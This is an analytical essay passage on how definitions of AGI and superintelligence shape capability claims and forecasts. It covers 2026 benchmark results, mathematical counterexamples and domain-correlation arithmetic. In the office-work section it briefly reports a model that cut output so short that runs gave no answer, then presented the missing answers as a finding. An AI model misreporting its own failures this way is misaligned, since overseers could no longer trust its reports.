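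The evidence since then mostly supports Ngo's view of how machines acquire their abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, which can prove theorems and has beaten a Pokémon game, is much more like a general learner than a specialised service. But Drexler's picture still fits how people use such models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a model write and test programs for solving a puzzle, and another component inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

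Bostrom counts a collective as superintelligent if it performs well enough, so in principle Drexler's services could qualify. But a domain test could easily give them too much credit. If we record the best program's score in each domain, a set of programs that can't exchange information would get the same cognitive profile as a team that works together perfectly.

Coordination can matter more than individual skill. Suppose a project requires 20 specialists to work one after another, and each does its own job perfectly. If each of the 19 handovers succeeds 95% of the time and nobody catches the errors, the project succeeds only 38% of the time, even though every specialist would get full marks if tested individually.

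A test can also underestimate a system by leaving out the software around the model. Zeng and colleagues built a system in which a model writes a game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games without this system and 95% with it, with no change to the model itself. Those games are easier than the private ones, and nobody had independently verified the result.

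It is hard to know whether the added software would help with anything else. The Foundation found that a purpose-built system raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% in one game, but the same combination still scored 0% in another. Software that lets a model remember its reasoning should be useful for many tasks, while software that contains strategies for a particular game mostly reflects the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

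To test a collection of services fairly, a tester could set up the arrangement in advance and use it unchanged in every domain. If engineers have to rearrange the services for every new project, the score partly measures the engineers' ability. The test should include long projects that need several kinds of expertise, and the collection should have to decide for itself which service does what. The test should also include tasks that none of the services can do yet, to see whether the collection can develop a new service to do them.

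## How close are AI systems, and how does the definition change forecasts?

As of December 2026, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that every mathematician who tried had failed to solve, but the leading public models still fail at much ordinary office work. None of them is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. How close they seem to superintelligence, and when forecasters expect them to reach it, depends heavily on which people a definition compares them with and how many domains it covers.

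### Mathematics

Suppose we draw some points on a sheet of paper and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but arranging them as two equilateral triangles with a shared side gives five. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the highest possible count grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

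The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. For example, one such formula turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²), and subtracting x² from the second number reverses it. The conjecture proposed a simple test for when such a formula has a polynomial reverse. By July, a counterexample from work with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the test fails for lists of three or more numbers. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

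The invariant subspace problem is whether every well-behaved rule for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a generalisation of ordinary space, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. In ordinary space, a spinning globe's axis stays where it is while most lines through its centre move. On December 2, Anthropic published a counterexample by an internal Claude model. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three separate proof checkers accepted the formal version. Claude's proof contradicts a 2023 preprint by Per Enflo, who built a similar counterexample for a different kind of space in the 1980s. The preprint argued that no counterexample exists for Hilbert spaces.

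Each result is compared with the work of everyone who had worked on the problem, including some of the best mathematicians of the past century. They are a much stronger group than the 99th percentile of experts, but they worked separately and with the tools of their time. The results therefore don't meet the standard of Genewein and colleagues, who compare a machine with tens of thousands of coordinated experts.

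It also matters whether the AI worked alone. The OpenAI and Claude models found their arguments themselves, whereas the Jacobian counterexample came from people working with an AI. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that in November an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have solved another famous problem with Claude's help. Such work can show that a person with an AI surpasses earlier mathematicians, but not that the AI could have done so alone.

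The unit distance, Jacobian and invariant subspace results all disprove a general claim by constructing a counterexample. They are weaker evidence of whether AI can choose good questions or develop a theory that other mathematicians can use. The best AI systems therefore surpass everyone on some research problems, but nobody has shown that they do so across mathematics.

### Forecasting and software

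Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison because predictions can be checked against what happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Most of these systems are specialised, and general models are about six months behind them.

It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the condition never comes true, nobody finds out whether the forecast was good. Matching the best forecasters is also some way short of greatly exceeding them.

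In software, we know more about how models compare with each other than about how they compare with people. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with separate scores for some domains. GPT-6 Astra has a record 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on 206 tasks from 11 domains but did badly at software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

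The research organisation METR measures how long people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. This *time horizon* is one of the main inputs to AI forecasts, but it depends on the skill of the people timed. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo notes that more skilled people seem to have attempted the longer tasks. A task that takes an expert a day and an average programmer a week could count as either one day or five working days.

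Longer tasks also cost more to test, because METR has to pay skilled people to do them. Kokotajlo worried that METR might have to give up by 2027. Projects that take months have no adequate human baseline, even though a superintelligence should be most impressive on them.

### Ordinary office work

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its own employees' jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results against the requirements for human staff. The best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

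The models generally did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clear one.

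A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including these two newer ones, and none met the employee standard.

These tests come from a single organisation, and the standard describes acceptable work without showing how often employees achieve it on their first attempt. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and removing tasks that models can do lowers their average score. Still, the tests require only competent professional work, which is far below the level of the best people in the world.

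A score of 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to replacing these employees, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest. The same caution applies to the claim in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* that current systems are closer to 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%. Without a scale for measuring the distance, such figures are impressions and can't support a forecast.

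### Learning, physical skill and social understanding

Late-2026 models can learn some unfamiliar things quickly. The best systems finish the video games in ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, in about as many moves as a typical person, or fewer. But these games don't test whether a system can learn a job over several months.

Progress from one model to the next can also look like a single model learning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty within six months. This happened as new models replaced old ones, so it doesn't show that any single model improved with practice. In late 2025 Kokotajlo thought that continual learning and learning from little data were the two most plausible remaining limits of current AI, though he also thought that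 human-level performance might be only a few years away. To test properly whether AI systems learn on the job, researchers could give them and new employees the same job for six months and track how much each improves, which none of the benchmarks above does.

The evidence is thinnest for physical skill. Epoch's graphics task tests visual judgement against a professional's, but it doesn't involve moving anything. GDPx covers designing hardware but not handling it. To show that AI surpasses all humans at physical work, a robot would have to compete with surgeons, craftspeople and athletes, and a result from one kind of work would be weak evidence about the others.

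The Turing test is a well-known test of social ability, but it uses the wrong baseline for superintelligence. A judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that GPT-4.5 decisively passed the test in 2025. This shows that the model could pass for an ordinary person in conversation, but not that it deals with people better than good negotiators, teachers or therapists do.

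### The same evidence under different definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that AI has already reached AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance. It did not support the claim under definitions based on how efficiently a system learns, and there was too little evidence about whether AI could replace workers to judge the claim under economic definitions.

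The late-2026 evidence also supports different answers. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies and calls it "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition deliberately leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, the two areas where we know least about how AI compares with humans.

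AI companies set higher bars. In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work with economic value. A model that leaves mistakes for employees to fix is not highly autonomous, so Epoch's results count against it more under this definition than under Mollick's. This wording has financial consequences. Scientific American reports that under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft keeps certain rights to OpenAI's technology until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI.

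In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes "powerful AI" as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". He gives several examples, and the evidence that AI can do them varies. AI has proved unsolved theorems. It can write large programs, though the evidence comparing it with humans is weak. Whether it can write extremely good novels is a matter of taste. Someone who relied on the examples could therefore declare success much earlier than someone who compared AI with Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

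Definitions of superintelligence require even more. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Suleyman (2025), who leads Microsoft's AI division, defines it in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* as AI that performs far better than humans at all tasks. His definition isn't limited to cognitive tasks, so it clearly includes carpentry and nursing.

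The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, provides the most specific tests. Its "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, such a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. Epoch's results aren't decisive for this test, because a company might fix many of the models' weaknesses in three months. But nobody has shown anything close to success in 95% of remote jobs.

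Its definition of artificial superintelligence, or ASI, adds a margin. The machine's lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional, in virtually all cognitive tasks. If s stands for ability in standard deviations above the median professional, then:

s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × s(best human)

The machine must be three times as far above the median as the best person is. If the best person is 3 standard deviations above the median, the machine must be 9 above. On a bell curve, only about one person in nine billion billion would be that good. This clearly defines "greatly exceeds", but no sample of people could show whether a machine had reached that level.

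| Definition | People to surpass or match | Domains | Met in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Mollick | most experts | most intellectual tasks on a computer | almost |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | humans | most economically valuable work | not shown |
| Powerful AI, Amodei | Nobel Prize winners | most relevant fields | perhaps in mathematics, not shown in most fields |
| TED-AI, AI Futures Project | top experts | virtually all cognitive tasks | no |
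| Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | no |
| ASI, AI Futures Project | the best humans, by a very large margin | virtually all cognitive tasks | no |
| Superintelligence, Suleyman | humans, by a large margin | all tasks | no |

### When does the clock start?

Forecasting questions have the same difficulty, and some depend on two definitions at once. On the forecasting website Metaculus, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks how long it will take to get from weak AGI to the "first superintelligent AI". The median answer in late October 2025 was 32.6 months. *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Barnett, 2020) asks the same about the "first superintelligent oracle", an AI that answers questions, and the median was 22.4 months.

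At that time, forecasters expected weak AGI in September 2027. Adding the medians to that date gives roughly August 2029 for the oracle and June 2030 for the superintelligent AI. The order makes sense because an oracle doesn't need physical skill, so our ignorance about that skill hardly matters. Its answers would still have to be right, so a model that mislabels its own errors as discoveries is a problem under either wording. However, the ten-month difference is small compared with the uncertainty. The range for the oracle alone ran from 5 months to 13 years, and different forecasters answered the two questions.

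A forecast of the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence depends heavily on how weak AGI is defined. A system counts as weak AGI if it passes a version of the Turing test and three narrow tests. Solving the invariant subspace problem would not help a system qualify, because none of the tests covers research mathematics. If a company trained a model specifically for the four tests, weak AGI would arrive earlier and the gap would grow, even if the date of superintelligence stayed the same. Forecasting the date of superintelligence directly would avoid this problem.

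### How far wording moves the date

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, AI researchers' forecasts depended heavily on the milestone. The median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation.

The date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. Yet changing the wording moved the median by 69 years, perhaps because "occupation" makes people think of whole careers and "task" of isolated pieces of work. According to the AI Futures Project, answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a certain year or for the year in which it would reach a certain probability.

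Those dates are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the most pessimistic about AI's speed, and AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as advances they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

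New evidence can also move forecasts by more than a year even when the definition stays the same. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the median date for an AI that can fully automate coding in mid-2032. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

By November, both forecasters expected a harder milestone to arrive sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even Lifland and colleagues' fastest forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would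 have so large an effect by November.

A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This definition lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A company might prefer a thousand fast AI researchers even if the human team were better at explaining results to the public. TED-AI doesn't allow this, because it has to match top experts in virtually every task. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

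Their wording for TED-AI also varies. In the November forecast it can automate "all white-collar work", and elsewhere it is "better than" top experts. In the 2025 test it only had to match them and automate 95% of remote jobs. The other 5% could include some of the hardest jobs, so someone who takes "all" literally should expect a later date.

### Ten domains at fifty per cent

Forecasts for superintelligence also depend on whether AI reaches the required level in different domains at about the same time. Suppose there are ten domains, and AI has a 50% chance of passing the threshold in each by a given year. The chance that it passes all ten by then is about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰) if the outcomes are independent, but 50% if they are perfectly correlated, so that AI passes either all of the thresholds or none.

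For a case in between, let C be a random number that represents AI's general progress by that year. Each domain's difficulty is drawn independently from the same distribution as C, and AI passes the domain if C is greater than that difficulty. AI then has a 50% chance of passing each domain, and its margins (C minus the difficulty) in any two domains have a correlation of 0.5.

AI passes all ten domains only if C is larger than all ten difficulties. Since C is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven numbers, the chance of this is 1 in 11, or 9%. AI passes at least nine domains if C is the largest or second largest, which has a chance of 2 in 11, or 18%.

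| Correlation | All ten domains | At least nine | At least six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 18% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 23% | 31% | 48% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 0.8 row assumes bell curves and general progress that varies twice as much as the difficulties. Forecasts are similar in every row when the definition requires success in "most" domains, but they depend much more on how closely the domains are linked when it requires success in "all" or "virtually all" of them.

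Current AI seems well above the first row, at least for work on a computer. In the factor analyses of language models, benchmark scores were strongly correlated, even after allowing for progress over time. Differences between the leading models are also small compared with overall progress. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's deficit in software engineering was 3 points, while the best score on Epoch's index had been rising by about 14 points a year. If software engineering has advanced at a similar rate, the deficit equals less than three months of progress.

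However, those are correlations between models' scores, while the calculation depends on how closely the dates of passing human thresholds are linked. Suppose AI starts with the same score in chess and cooking and gains 10 points a year in both, but the best people score 60 in chess and 90 in cooking. AI's two scores are perfectly correlated, yet it passes people in chess three years before it does in cooking. This may be why AI can surpass everyone on a famous mathematical problem while falling short of an ordinary employee at other tasks.

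AI that does AI research could link the dates more closely, since faster research would help in many domains at once. The AI Futures Project's model relies on such a link. It mainly forecasts how well AI can do AI research and then converts this into general ability, a step the group calls very rough. The link is probably weaker for physical skill, because robots take time to build and have to practise in the real world.

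AI is also no longer equally likely to pass every domain. Suppose it has a 95% chance of passing each of nine domains but only a 20% chance of passing the tenth. Its chance of passing all ten is then about 13% if the results are independent and 20% if they are as closely correlated as possible. In this case the correlation makes little difference, and the forecast depends mostly on the domain where progress is slowest. That domain may be open-ended judgement or learning over several months if the definition covers only work on a computer, and may well be physical skill if it covers all tasks.
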